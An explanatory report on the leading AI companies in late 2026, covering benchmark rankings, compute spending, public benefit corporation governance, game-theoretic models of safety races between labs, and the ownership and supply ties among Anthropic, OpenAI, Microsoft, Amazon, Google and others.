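# Competition among the leading AI companies and how those companies are governed

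## Which companies lead in AI, and how is a company controlled?

A frontier lab is a company that trains artificial intelligence models at or near the highest current level of capability. By a generous count, nine companies qualify in December 2026, five American-owned and four Chinese. They compete for customers, engineers, chips and investors' money. Two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, adopted unusual legal structures meant to keep profit from overriding a safety mission. How well such structures can work depends on how intense the competition is and on ordinary company law.

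| Lab | Origin | Owner | Main business |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Began in 2015 as a nonprofit | The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation (26%), Microsoft, other investors and staff | ChatGPT subscriptions; model access for businesses |
| Anthropic | Former OpenAI staff started it in 2021 | Founders, staff, investors such as Amazon and Google, and stock market buyers since November 2026 | Claude models, mostly for businesses |
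| Google DeepMind | DeepMind (London, 2010), which Google bought in 2014 and merged with its own Google Brain team in 2023 | Alphabet, a listed company | Gemini models for Google's search, cloud and apps |
| Meta | Facebook's research lab, from 2013 | Meta Platforms, a listed company | Muse models for its social networks, which live on advertising |
| SpaceX's AI division | Elon Musk started it as xAI in 2023 | SpaceX, a listed company since June 2026 | Grok models, beside rockets and satellite internet |
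| DeepSeek | Grew out of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer in 2023 | Private company of its founder, Liang Wenfeng | Low-cost open models |
| Alibaba | Its cloud division's Qwen team | Alibaba Group, a listed company | Qwen models, beside online retail and cloud computing |
| Moonshot AI | Started in Beijing in 2023 | Founders and private investors, Alibaba among them | Kimi models and chatbot |
| Zhipu | Came out of Tsinghua University in 2019 | A listed company in Hong Kong | GLM models for businesses and government |

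The cut-off is somewhat arbitrary. In the October 2026 ranking on Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks*, a model from the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi scored 55.2%, just above SpaceX's Grok 4.7.

### Who is ahead

Anthropic leads narrowly on the Intelligence Index, a much-used composite of nine tests from the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis (2026) that gives equal weight to office work, coding, science and general knowledge. Anthropic's best model scores 65 points, according to the firm's *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* page. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scores 62, based on the five-point gain over its predecessor reported in the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Google is third with 61, according to the firm's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

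This order is only a few weeks old. On 27 October Anthropic led with 58 points. A day later Google took first place with 59, as Artificial Analysis reported in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). By mid-November Anthropic had retaken the lead and OpenAI had also passed Google.

The order also depends on what one measures. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested the models on 206 very hard tasks in eleven fields, including chip design, law and biology. OpenAI came first with 19.3%, Anthropic second with 16.4%, and Google's best model scored 10.9%, a much wider gap than on the Intelligence Index. The two leaders would have scored higher without their safety filters, which block some tasks in biology and computer security. Rankings like this therefore lower a model's score for caution, which a customer with a legitimate biology problem might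 consider fair.

Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, gives a third ranking. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese technology site's digest of the ranking, lists Google first in the week to 22 November with 1,527 points, Meta's best model fourth with 1,511 and Anthropic's seventh with 1,503. The best Chinese model, from Moonshot, came 22nd with 1,488. Arena uses the chess rating scale, on which a lead of *d* points implies that the stronger side wins with probability 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)). Google's 39-point lead over Moonshot therefore implies that voters would prefer its answer about 56% of the time, which is a very small gap for everyday questions. On the harder tasks of the Intelligence Index, Moonshot's best model scored 46 in late October against Anthropic's 58, and the best from DeepSeek and Zhipu scored 32.

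Google, Anthropic and OpenAI trade the lead from month to month, with Meta and SpaceX within reach and the Chinese labs further back on difficult work. On Vals AI's October ranking, Google had 68.9%, Anthropic 67.0%, OpenAI 63.1%, Meta 58.2% and SpaceX 55.0%. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes Arena scores that placed xAI second as recently as March, eight points behind Anthropic. None of the three leaders can count on staying in front if it pauses for a few months.

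### Weights, and what they cost

A model is a very long list of numbers called weights. During training, the lab runs text, images and practice tasks through the model and adjusts the weights after each batch to make the next outputs a little better. Once training ends, anyone who has the weights and enough computers can run the model without asking the lab that made it.

A lab can therefore make each model closed or open-weight. In a closed release, it keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access through an app or a programming interface. It can then watch for misuse, turn a customer away or withdraw the model. In an open-weight release, it publishes the weights for anyone to download, run and modify, and no one can recall the copies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their best models closed. The Chinese labs publish the weights of many of theirs, and the best open-weight models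 trail the leading models by some months.

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. Labs also pay for many failed experiments and for more chips to serve customers. The industry calls all this processing power "compute". Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports from the company's filing for its stock market listing that Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026, against revenue of $11.6 billion. According to the filing, the company has also committed to spending between $542 billion and $567 billion on future compute and infrastructure, or roughly twelve years of revenue at that quarter's rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the commitments at about $800 billion.

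OpenAI had $13.07 billion in revenue and $34 billion in costs in 2025, according to leaked financial statements that Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* summarises.

Google, Meta and Alibaba can pay much of such a bill with money from advertising or retail. A company that sells only AI has to find the money elsewhere until its revenue catches up. According to Frazier (2025), in *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development*, OpenAI's founders set up a nonprofit in 2015 but had concluded by 2019 that donations could never pay for frontier models, so they added a for-profit arm that capped investors' earnings. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the time of its filing and still held $131 billion, which suggests that the money is mostly there to make its commitments credible. It went to the stock market anyway, offering new shares worth between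 $56 billion and $62.5 billion at the $70 to $78 a share in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). SpaceX had listed in June, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expected OpenAI to follow in 2027.

People who put in sums like these want a return, and usually some say in how the company earns it.

### From shareholders to the chief executive

Shareholders control an ordinary company indirectly, through a board of directors. Each share normally carries one vote, and shareholders use their votes to elect the directors. The board appoints the chief executive, sets their pay and can dismiss them. The chief executive runs the company and hires everyone else. Shareholders cannot order the chief executive to release a model or hold one back. If they dislike what the company does, their remedy is to elect different directors, who may then appoint a different chief executive.

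A shareholder's share of the votes can differ from their share of the company, because a company can issue several classes of shares with different rights. Suppose the founders keep 10 million shares with ten votes each and the public buys 90 million shares with one vote each. The founders own a tenth of the company but cast 100 million of the 190 million votes, nearly 53%, so they choose the whole board. A company can also issue shares that carry votes but no claim on profits, or a claim on profits but no votes, and Anthropic has issued both kinds.

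Stock exchanges class a business as a controlled company when a single holder or group has more than half the votes for directors. They normally require listed companies to have a majority of independent directors, but exempt controlled companies. People who buy the other shares own part of the business, but the controlling holder or group can outvote them every time.

Directors owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to use their power loyally and carefully for the organisation they serve. Loyalty forbids them from enriching themselves at its expense, and care requires them to inform themselves before they decide. The organisation's purpose strongly affects what this duty requires of them.

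Most big American companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI's business, are registered in Delaware, so Delaware's law matters most. *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) explains that directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation must seek to maximise its long-term value for stockholders. They may look after workers, customers or the wider public only as a means to that end. The rule is less strict than it sounds, because courts seldom second-guess a business decision made by informed directors with no personal stake in it. A board that delayed a risky product could nearly always argue that a disaster would have hurt stockholders too.

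A nonprofit has no shareholders and may not pay out profits. Its directors owe their duty to its stated purpose and typically choose their own successors. Because there is no owner to complain when they stray from that purpose, the state's attorney general is responsible for enforcing it on the public's behalf. Frazier doubts that attorneys general still have the resources or political will to do this against very large companies. But they do have the power, and it is the most obvious omission from the legal form that both OpenAI and Anthropic now use.

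### The public benefit corporation

Delaware created the public benefit corporation, or PBC, in August 2013, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* (2013). A PBC is a for-profit company with shareholders, dividends and an elected board, but its founding charter must also name at least one specific public benefit. Anthropic's charter names the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

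Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, the board must balance three interests:

- the stockholders' financial interests,
- the best interests of the people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and
- the public benefit in the charter.

The statute does not rank the three interests or specify how much of one the board may trade for another. To satisfy the directors' duty, a decision about the balance need only be informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning shares does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest, so even a director with a fortune in company stock may count as disinterested. Every two years the company must report to its stockholders on how it has promoted the benefit. It need not share the report with anyone else unless its charter or bylaws require it.

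Only shareholders may sue over the balance, and only if they hold, alone or together, at least 2% of the outstanding shares. In a company listed on a national exchange, $2 million worth of shares is enough if that is less than 2%. An ordinary Delaware corporation sets no minimum holding for the comparable suit, according to Open Casebook, an online legal textbook. At Anthropic's $70 to $78 a share, $2 million buys between 25,600 and 28,600 shares, so a small fund or a few wealthy individuals could meet the threshold. OpenAI remains unlisted, so its shareholders would need the full 2%. In a company worth $500 billion, that is $10 billion of shares, and very few people or institutions own that much of OpenAI.

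The public cannot sue to enforce this balance. An AI company's board must weigh the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, but the statute expressly provides that directors owe those people no duty as a result. It also gives the attorney general no role in enforcing the balance, unlike the law for nonprofits. Someone who believed that a PBC was betraying its mission would have to become a substantial shareholder before suing.

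Even shareholders who qualify have a hard time. On 29 July 2026 the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's business court, decided *Drakes Landing*, the case that Greco and Guarnera discuss. MPower Financing, a student lender and a PBC, had run short of cash. A committee of independent directors accepted a rescue that raised two lenders' share of the common stock from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other stockholders sued, arguing that the committee had not done enough to get the best deal for them.

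When an ordinary company is being sold, its directors must seek the highest price reasonably available. The court held that directors of a PBC have no such duty, because it would displace the other two interests. It dismissed the claim because the plaintiffs accepted that the committee was disinterested. It left open whether courts might examine more closely, in a later sale, how directors balance the interests. The plaintiffs had complained only about money, so nobody in the case argued for the public benefit.

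The public benefit corporation (PBC) form protects directors who hold back a dangerous model at great cost to shareholders, provided they informed themselves before deciding. It protects directors who release the model almost as well. Which decision a board makes will depend mostly on who picks the directors, and the PBC statute leaves that to the company's share classes and charter.

### The right to decide and the ability to make it stick

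Statutes, charters and share classes determine who has the legal right to make a decision. The practical ability to make it hold depends on the people whose work, money and computers the company cannot do without. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) draws a similar line between having the right to intervene and actually intervening, and recalls the best-known case. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board used its legal right to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Staff revolted and investors applied heavy pressure, though neither group had a vote. Four days later Altman was back, and most of the directors behind the dismissal were on their way out.

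## Why might competition lead to less care?

A lab that spends two extra months testing a model gives its rivals two months to overtake it. Its directors may be legally free to wait and still decide that falling behind is too great a risk. If every lab reasons this way, all of them may end up taking less care than any of them would like. This is usually called a race to the bottom, in which each company cuts back on safety because it expects its rivals to do the same.

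Since 2013, philosophers, economists and political scientists have built mathematical models to work out when that reasoning holds. It does not always hold. The models are useful for finding out which facts the argument depends on, but not for estimating the actual chance of a disaster, because the researchers chose the starting numbers.

### The original race model

Much of the later work builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models *n* teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, so taking more precautions slows it down. The team with the highest score wins, and then either succeeds, with probability *s*, or causes a disaster, with probability 1 − *s*.

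Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* is the "enmity" between teams. If *e* is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and that all teams have chosen the same safety level *s*. If one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and each win it takes from a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε. Teams keep cutting safety until the gain, ε*se*/μ, equals the loss, ε/*n*. That happens at *s* = μ/(*en*), or at total safety if the formula gives more than 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

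When μ = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, and the risk of disaster is 50%. Five teams each choose one fifth, and the risk is 80%. Adding teams raises the risk because each has a smaller chance of winning, and so less to lose by gambling. Enmity raises it because teams mind losing more. If the two teams halve their enmity, they choose complete safety. A larger μ also lowers the risk, because differences in skill then outweigh anything a team could gain by skimping on safety.

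Surprisingly, disaster can become more likely when all teams can see everyone's capability. The leader then has to worry only about the runner-up. If the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety level *s*, the runner-up can win by setting its own safety just below *s* − Δ. It will do so unless it values the leader's success at least as much as winning this way, that is, unless (1 − *e*)*s* is at least *s* − Δ. The highest safety level at which the leader still wins is therefore Δ/*e*. With full enmity (*e* = 1), a leader ahead by 0.1 takes a tenth of the possible precautions. Averaged over randomly assigned capabilities, two teams with μ = 1 and *e* = 1 cause a disaster two-thirds of the time, up from half.

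This result depends heavily on the assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, instead assume that a better score improves the odds of winning without guaranteeing it. They call a race "decisive" when a small lead greatly improves those odds, and found that decisive races are usually more dangerous. Making capabilities public, rather than letting each side know only its own, raised the risk only in highly decisive races. In other races it lowered the risk, because rivals often learned that they were far apart and competed less.

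### A worked race between two labs

A smaller game shows how much the labs' choices depend on the harm a disaster would do to the labs themselves. Two equal labs compete for a prize of 10, and each chooses to be careful or to rush. Disaster follows 10% of the time if a careful lab wins and 30% of the time if a rushing lab wins. Labs that make the same choice each win half the time, but a lab that rushes against a careful rival wins 80% of the time, so the chance of disaster in that case is 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 10% = 26%. The winner collects the prize only if no disaster follows. If one does, each lab loses *L*, whoever caused it.

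Each lab's expected payoff is then:

| A lab's own choice | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Careful | 4.5 − 0.1*L* | 1.8 − 0.26*L* |
| Rush | 5.6 − 0.26*L* | 3.5 − 0.3*L* |

The lone rusher's 5.6, for example, is an 80% chance of winning times a 70% chance of no disaster times the prize of 10.

Against a careful rival, rushing adds 1.1 to a lab's expected prize and 16 percentage points to the risk of disaster, so it is worthwhile if *L* is below 6.875 (1.1/0.16). Against a rival that is already rushing, it adds 1.7 to the expected prize and only 4 points to the risk, because one lab's care does little to reduce the risk when the rushing rival is likely to win. Rushing is then worthwhile if *L* is below 42.5.

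Both labs always prefer both being careful to both rushing. But when *L* is below 6.875, both rush, because rushing is the better choice whatever the other lab does. At *L* = 5, for example, each lab gets 4 if both are careful and 2 if both rush, but a lab that rushes alone gets 4.3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applied the term to the AI industry in the summer of 2026, citing a petition in which more than 1,200 AI lab employees blamed "intense competitive pressure".

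Promises do not help in this range, because a lab would break its word even if it were certain that the other would keep its own. Inspection alone does not help either, since it only reveals the cheating, but adding a penalty can. At *L* = 5, an expected penalty above 1.5 makes care the better choice in every case. If inspectors catch half of all offenders, the fine has to exceed 3. If they catch more, the fine can be smaller.

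When *L* is between 6.875 and 42.5, each lab does best by copying the other, so mutual care and mutual rushing are both stable. A promise can now work, because a lab that believes its rival will be careful wants to be careful too. The confidence it needs falls as *L* rises, from at least 72% at *L* = 10 to 50% at *L* = 14 and 12% at *L* = 30. Verification is most valuable in this range because it provides that confidence. A law may need hardly any enforcement once the labs expect each other to obey it. But two labs that are already rushing will keep rushing unless someone gets both to stop at once, because neither gains by stopping alone.

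When *L* is above 42.5, each lab does better by being careful whatever its rival does, so the labs need no promises to be careful. They may still need a law to make them stop building the technology. At *L* = 50, even a careful race leaves each lab with an expected loss of 0.5, so both would be better off if nobody built it. But a lab that withdraws while its careful rival continues still faces a 10% chance of losing 50, an expected loss of 5, so it stays in the race.

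*The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a 2026 working paper by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, reaches a similar conclusion about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans across a wide range of mental work. Once the number of firms passes a critical point, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda, quoted by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), explains that a catastrophe would hit the firms whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win.

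*L* is the loss as the people running a lab count it, which can be far smaller than the loss to the world. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, point out that companies may give too little weight to the very worst accidents because a company can lose no more than it has. But executives who believe that a disaster could kill them and their families presumably put *L* very high. The same company could therefore be in the lowest range for a scandal that hurts strangers and in the highest for human extinction.

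Askell and her co-authors, all then at OpenAI, named five things that make cooperation between labs easier, each of which corresponds to part of the game. High trust means that each lab is confident its rival will be careful. Shared upside is what both gain if both are careful, and shared downside is what both lose by rushing. Low exposure means that a careful lab loses little if its rival cheats, whereas in this game its expected prize drops from 4.5 to 1.8. Low advantage means that a lab gains little by cheating. A policy that improves any of the five widens the range of conditions in which labs can be careful without putting themselves at too great a disadvantage.

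### Races in which labs can react

In the models so far, each lab chooses once, but real labs watch one another and adjust. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed at any moment, while safety knowledge advances at its own steady rate. Disaster becomes possible only when the more capable firm gets ahead of that knowledge. Each firm can race or practise pacing, which here means pausing until safety knowledge catches up.

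They found the same three ranges as in the worked game. When the danger is low, only racing is stable. When it is intermediate, both racing and pacing are stable, and when it is high, only pacing is. Faster progress in safety research and patience about profits both favour pacing. Secrecy undermines it, because a firm that can hide a new capability until release can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes cheating more tempting.

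That seems to contradict Armstrong and his co-authors, who found that knowledge of rivals increased the danger. But their teams set their level of safety only once, so none can speed up later in response to a rival that cheats. Since the leading labs release new models every few weeks, the version in which teams can react is probably the better guide. It gives a reason to verify what labs have built internally as well as what they have published.

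*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) distinguishes two reasons a lab might go too fast. Speed improves its odds of winning the commercial prize, and the lab bears only part of the danger its speed creates. With *N* equal labs, one more month of delay must reduce the danger by *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π before a lab will accept it, where *r* is the monthly cost of waiting for the money, κ measures how strongly a head start improves the odds, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. With Gan's numbers, each lab requires a reduction of 5.0% per month of delay when there are two labs, 8.3% when there are three, and 10.6% when there are four. Under a rule binding all the labs, a reduction of 0.25% would be enough to justify the delay.

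In Gan's main scenario, three racing labs go from AI that automates programming to AI that outperforms every human scientist in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they take 69 months and the chance is 6%. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from another group's scenario, then set the parameter κ so that racing labs would choose that speed. The figures therefore illustrate how far apart the two outcomes can be and are not a forecast. Gan also found that a single lab adopting the slow pace achieves much less than a common rule does. If one lab slows down a little, its rivals may slow down or speed up, depending on the size of the prize.

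### When the assumptions fail

All these models assume some advantage in coming first. Suppose the winner in the worked game gets 7 of the 10 and the loser keeps 3. A lab that rushes against a careful rival now expects 4.46 before counting the loss from a disaster, slightly less than the 4.5 it gets from being careful. Mutual care therefore becomes stable at any value of *L*. But a lab that fears its rival will rush may still rush too, because mutual rushing also remains stable when *L* is below 14.

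Askell and colleagues acknowledged that the first-mover advantage in AI might be weak. Late entrants can learn from a pioneer's research and mistakes, and the race may have no end point. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, show that firms may even enter too late, because each would like the others to do the experimenting. The market so far supports the view that the advantage is weak, with three labs overtaking one another for the top score within weeks and several more selling to large numbers of customers. But if AI systems begin to build their own more capable successors, a lead of a few months might become impossible to close, and labs that expect this will race for that lead now.

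Another assumption in the models is that being careful slows a company down. If a lone rusher in the worked game won only 60% of the time instead of 80%, care would be the better choice at every *L*, even zero. Some safety work probably causes this little delay, and some makes up for its delay by improving the product, since customers want a model that follows instructions. Holding back a finished model for months slows a company much more.

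When safety becomes easier to achieve, labs may also take more risks, an effect called risk compensation. In Gan's model, making safety research a quarter more productive would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if the labs kept their speed. But the labs speed up, so it falls only to 66%. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe found in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) that risk compensation can cancel out a safety improvement entirely.

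They also looked at unequal competitors, which the worked game leaves out. A laggard tends to hold back if it has no realistic chance of winning or is only moderately hostile towards the leader, but it is willing to cut corners if it is close behind a bitter rival. Some evidence suggests that people behave this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and players also responded to what their opponent had just done. The participants were playing a game and had no company or public to answer to, so the result is better evidence for the mechanism than for how a chief executive would behave.

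Finally, real labs disagree about the danger more than the labs in these models do, and a less worried lab can lead a more worried one to rush. Suppose one lab puts *L* at 5 and the other at 20. The first rushes whatever the other does. The second would be careful if the first were, but since the first rushes, it rushes too, and the risk is 30%.

A lab convinced that haste adds no risk will rush however large *L* is, so the threat of ruinous lawsuits after a disaster will not slow it down. A rule against the risky conduct itself would still bind the lab, which is a good reason not to rely on liability alone.

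### The race to the top

Competition can also reward care. In a race to the top, good safety practice wins a company customers, staff or favourable rules, and rivals copy the practice to keep up. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that his company, Anthropic, aimed from the start to build carefully, succeed commercially and make safety something AI companies compete on. In the worked game, a reward of just over 1.7 for being careful, about a sixth of the prize, would make care the better choice at any *L*.

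Business customers are one source of such a reward. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models companies that build products on a lab's AI and pay when it goes wrong. They will pay more for a safer model, so the lab has a reason to invest in safety, and competition among those customers generally increases the investment. This argument is a serious one in the case of a company like Anthropic, which sells mostly to businesses.

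Customer demand encourages companies to take care only over harms that the customer bears and can detect. A bank that uses an AI model will notice if the model makes errors in its accounts. It has much less reason to pay extra for a model that refuses to help a stranger make a biological weapon, and it can't easily check whether a model would refuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many potential harms from AI fall on third parties, and that companies have weaker incentives to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. The worst risks tend to have these features.

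A race to the top also works only if every lab that matters copies safer practices quickly. *Don't rely on a race to the top* points out that Meta published its safety framework 17 months after Anthropic published the first. It argues that pressure to be safer doesn't ensure that nobody acts unsafely. In the worked game, if one of two rushing labs becomes careful and the other does not, the risk falls only from 30% to 26%.

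Askell and colleagues asked why drug companies, which also gain by reaching the market early, do not race to the bottom on safety. The answer they found most plausible was that regulation, liability and market pressure together had made unsafe products expensive, which raised the minimum level of safety to one that most people accept. On that view, competition can raise safety above a minimum standard but is a poor way to create that standard.

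### Should a careful lab join the race?

Anthropic's founders entered the AI race even though they feared it would be dangerous. Amodei argues that staying out would deprive people of AI's benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian governments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he adds that the size of the risk depends on how developers train, test and restrain their systems, so it matters who the developers are. A lab at the frontier can also show that a precaution is affordable, and its views carry more weight with governments than those of a lab without customers.

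The models partly support this. If two labs would both rush, replacing one with a careful lab lowers the risk slightly, to 26%. If *L* is in the middle range and the careful lab can convince its rival that it will stay careful, the rival's best choice is to be careful too, and the risk drops to 10%. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors likewise found that a credible commitment to caution can slow competitors down.

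The reply is that a new competitor, however well-meaning, speeds up the others. In the worked game, a lab with no rival would earn 9 − 0.1*L* by being careful and 7 − 0.3*L* by rushing, so it would always be careful, and the risk would be 10%. If a second lab enters when *L* is below 6.875, both rush and the risk triples to 30%. The newcomer's good intentions don't prevent this, because it faces the same payoffs as the first lab.

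Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) warned that rapid progress might set off competitive races that lead companies to deploy untrustworthy systems. Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that the company had delayed its first Claude model by about six months, partly to avoid starting a race. OpenAI then released ChatGPT, and the race began anyway. By Amodei's account, the delay had real commercial costs, which gave Anthropic a reason not to repeat it. Karpf (2026) observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is now winning the race while warning about a race to the bottom.

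A lot therefore depends on how much more careful the newcomer is, and for how long. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) found that subsidising the more safety-conscious competitor does not reliably improve safety unless that competitor differs substantially from its rivals. The same should apply when investors and employees back a lab because it seems the most responsible.

The risk added by another lab also depends on how many are already racing. In the original model, when no team knows its own or any other team's capability and μ and *e* are both 1, a third team raises the risk of disaster from 50% to 67%, while a ninth raises it from 87.5% to 89%. The objection to joining was therefore strongest when few labs were near the frontier. About nine are there now, so one lab's withdrawal would probably change the risk little. The stronger objection to a careful leading lab is that it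 keeps advancing the frontier, which the other labs then try to match.

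## How much do the rivals depend on one another?

The leading AI companies are one another's shareholders, suppliers and customers as well as competitors, whereas the race models assume that each lab competes alone and gains only by winning. Google, which makes Gemini, owns more than an eighth of Anthropic and rents computers to it. Microsoft holds shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic. SpaceX leases chips to Anthropic that it could otherwise use for its own model, Grok.

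### Who owns and supplies whom

The oldest of these ties is between Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft received roughly 27% of OpenAI's business in the restructuring of October 2025, according to Virginia Business' *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* (2025). Any shares OpenAI has issued since then have diluted that stake. OpenAI agreed to buy $250 billion of computing from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), an investors' tally of such contracts, puts OpenAI's total at $730 billion, including about $300 billion with Oracle. OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in the quarter to 30 September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's revenue, according to Bishop's *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (2026).

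Microsoft and OpenAI have loosened their partnership twice. OpenAI's board could once have effectively ended it by declaring that the company had built AGI, but under the October 2025 terms, an independent panel of experts has to verify any such declaration. In April 2026, Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft*, 2026), so OpenAI can now sell them through Amazon or any other cloud. Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032 and no longer pays OpenAI a share of what it earns by reselling them. OpenAI still pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Next Phase of Microsoft Partnership*, these payments don't depend on technological progress, so declaring AGI would not end them.

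Anthropic has spread its ties across more companies. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports the two large stakes, using figures from the company's final prospectus. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists the minimum payments to the cloud providers.

| Partner | Its shares in Anthropic | What Anthropic buys from it |
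| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | 14.6% | At least $110.0 billion of cloud capacity, May 2026 to April 2036 |
| Google | 13.4% | At least $121.3 billion of cloud capacity, April 2026 to July 2033 |
| Microsoft | Part of a $26 billion sale in November 2026, besides earlier shares | At least $44.9 billion of cloud capacity, November 2026 to mid-2033 |
| Nvidia | $10 billion from the same sale | Chips, directly or through cloud companies |

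The $26 billion sale took place alongside the stock market listing, at the same price of $83 a share. Anthropic (2026) announced that the buyers were Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and four other makers of chips or memory: AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC. Google and Nvidia each committed $10 billion, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). The final prospectus puts Anthropic's total commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing.

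SpaceX, one of the largest suppliers, competes directly with Anthropic. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion for computing capacity into 2029 and expects the bill to reach about $3.1 billion a month, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). From early 2027 either company can cancel on 90 days' notice, which will let SpaceX take a large block of computers away from a rival. Cancelling would be expensive for SpaceX, since the deal's yearly value equals 63% of its revenue, according to *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

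### From Amazon's investment to Anthropic's cloud bill

Amazon's deal with Anthropic shows how an investment turns into spending on cloud services. In 2023 and 2024, Amazon lent Anthropic money through convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. The notes convert at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on the year of the loan, so Amazon gets shares from the first batch at a fortieth of the listing price.

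In April 2026 Amazon bought about $5 billion of non-voting shares in Anthropic. The same month, Anthropic signed a contract to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon, an average of $11 billion a year. If Anthropic spends less than the minimum, it must pay the difference, and it can leave only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix the breach.

Amazon also promised up to $15 billion more, in blocks of $5 billion. Each becomes available when Anthropic reaches a milestone for computing capacity, so the money arrives roughly as its bills grow. Anthropic uses this capacity to train Claude and run it for customers. Some customers buy Claude through their Amazon cloud accounts, and Amazon keeps a fee. Amazon turned only part of its old notes into shares at the listing. When the rest come due, it can recover the money by paying Anthropic less under their other contracts.

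Amazon has invested about $18 billion so far. Even if it pays out another $15 billion, its investment will cover only 30% of the $110 billion minimum bill, and the rest will have to come from customers and other investors.

Broadcom leases equipment to Anthropic and has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's debt in place of rent. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the contract forbids Anthropic from drawing any of this as cash. The debt normally carries 9% interest, which Broadcom adds to the amount owed.

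### Influence without votes

Amazon and Google hold Class N stock, which Anthropic issues mainly to "strategic business partners". A Class N share carries the same claim on profits as an ordinary share but no vote, except where the law requires one. It generally becomes an ordinary voting share if a partner sells it to an unaffiliated buyer.

The agreements also limit Amazon's ownership to 12% and Google's to 14.99%, although each company can waive its own limit. Amazon's 14.6% stake already exceeds its limit, presumably because the limit and the prospectus figure are based on different ways of counting shares. If Amazon converted all its remaining notes, it would own 23.6% of Anthropic and still have no say in electing directors.

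The partners' influence comes mainly from the chips they supply. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent 58 cents of every dollar of revenue on computing and infrastructure. Its minimum payments to Google amount to only about 4% of the yearly revenue of Google's parent, Alphabet, so Google could do without Anthropic much more easily than the reverse. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that cloud companies may put their own needs first, or those of "competitors in which they have invested". When chips are scarce, a supplier can affect how quickly a customer trains its next model, even without a vote in the customer's decisions.

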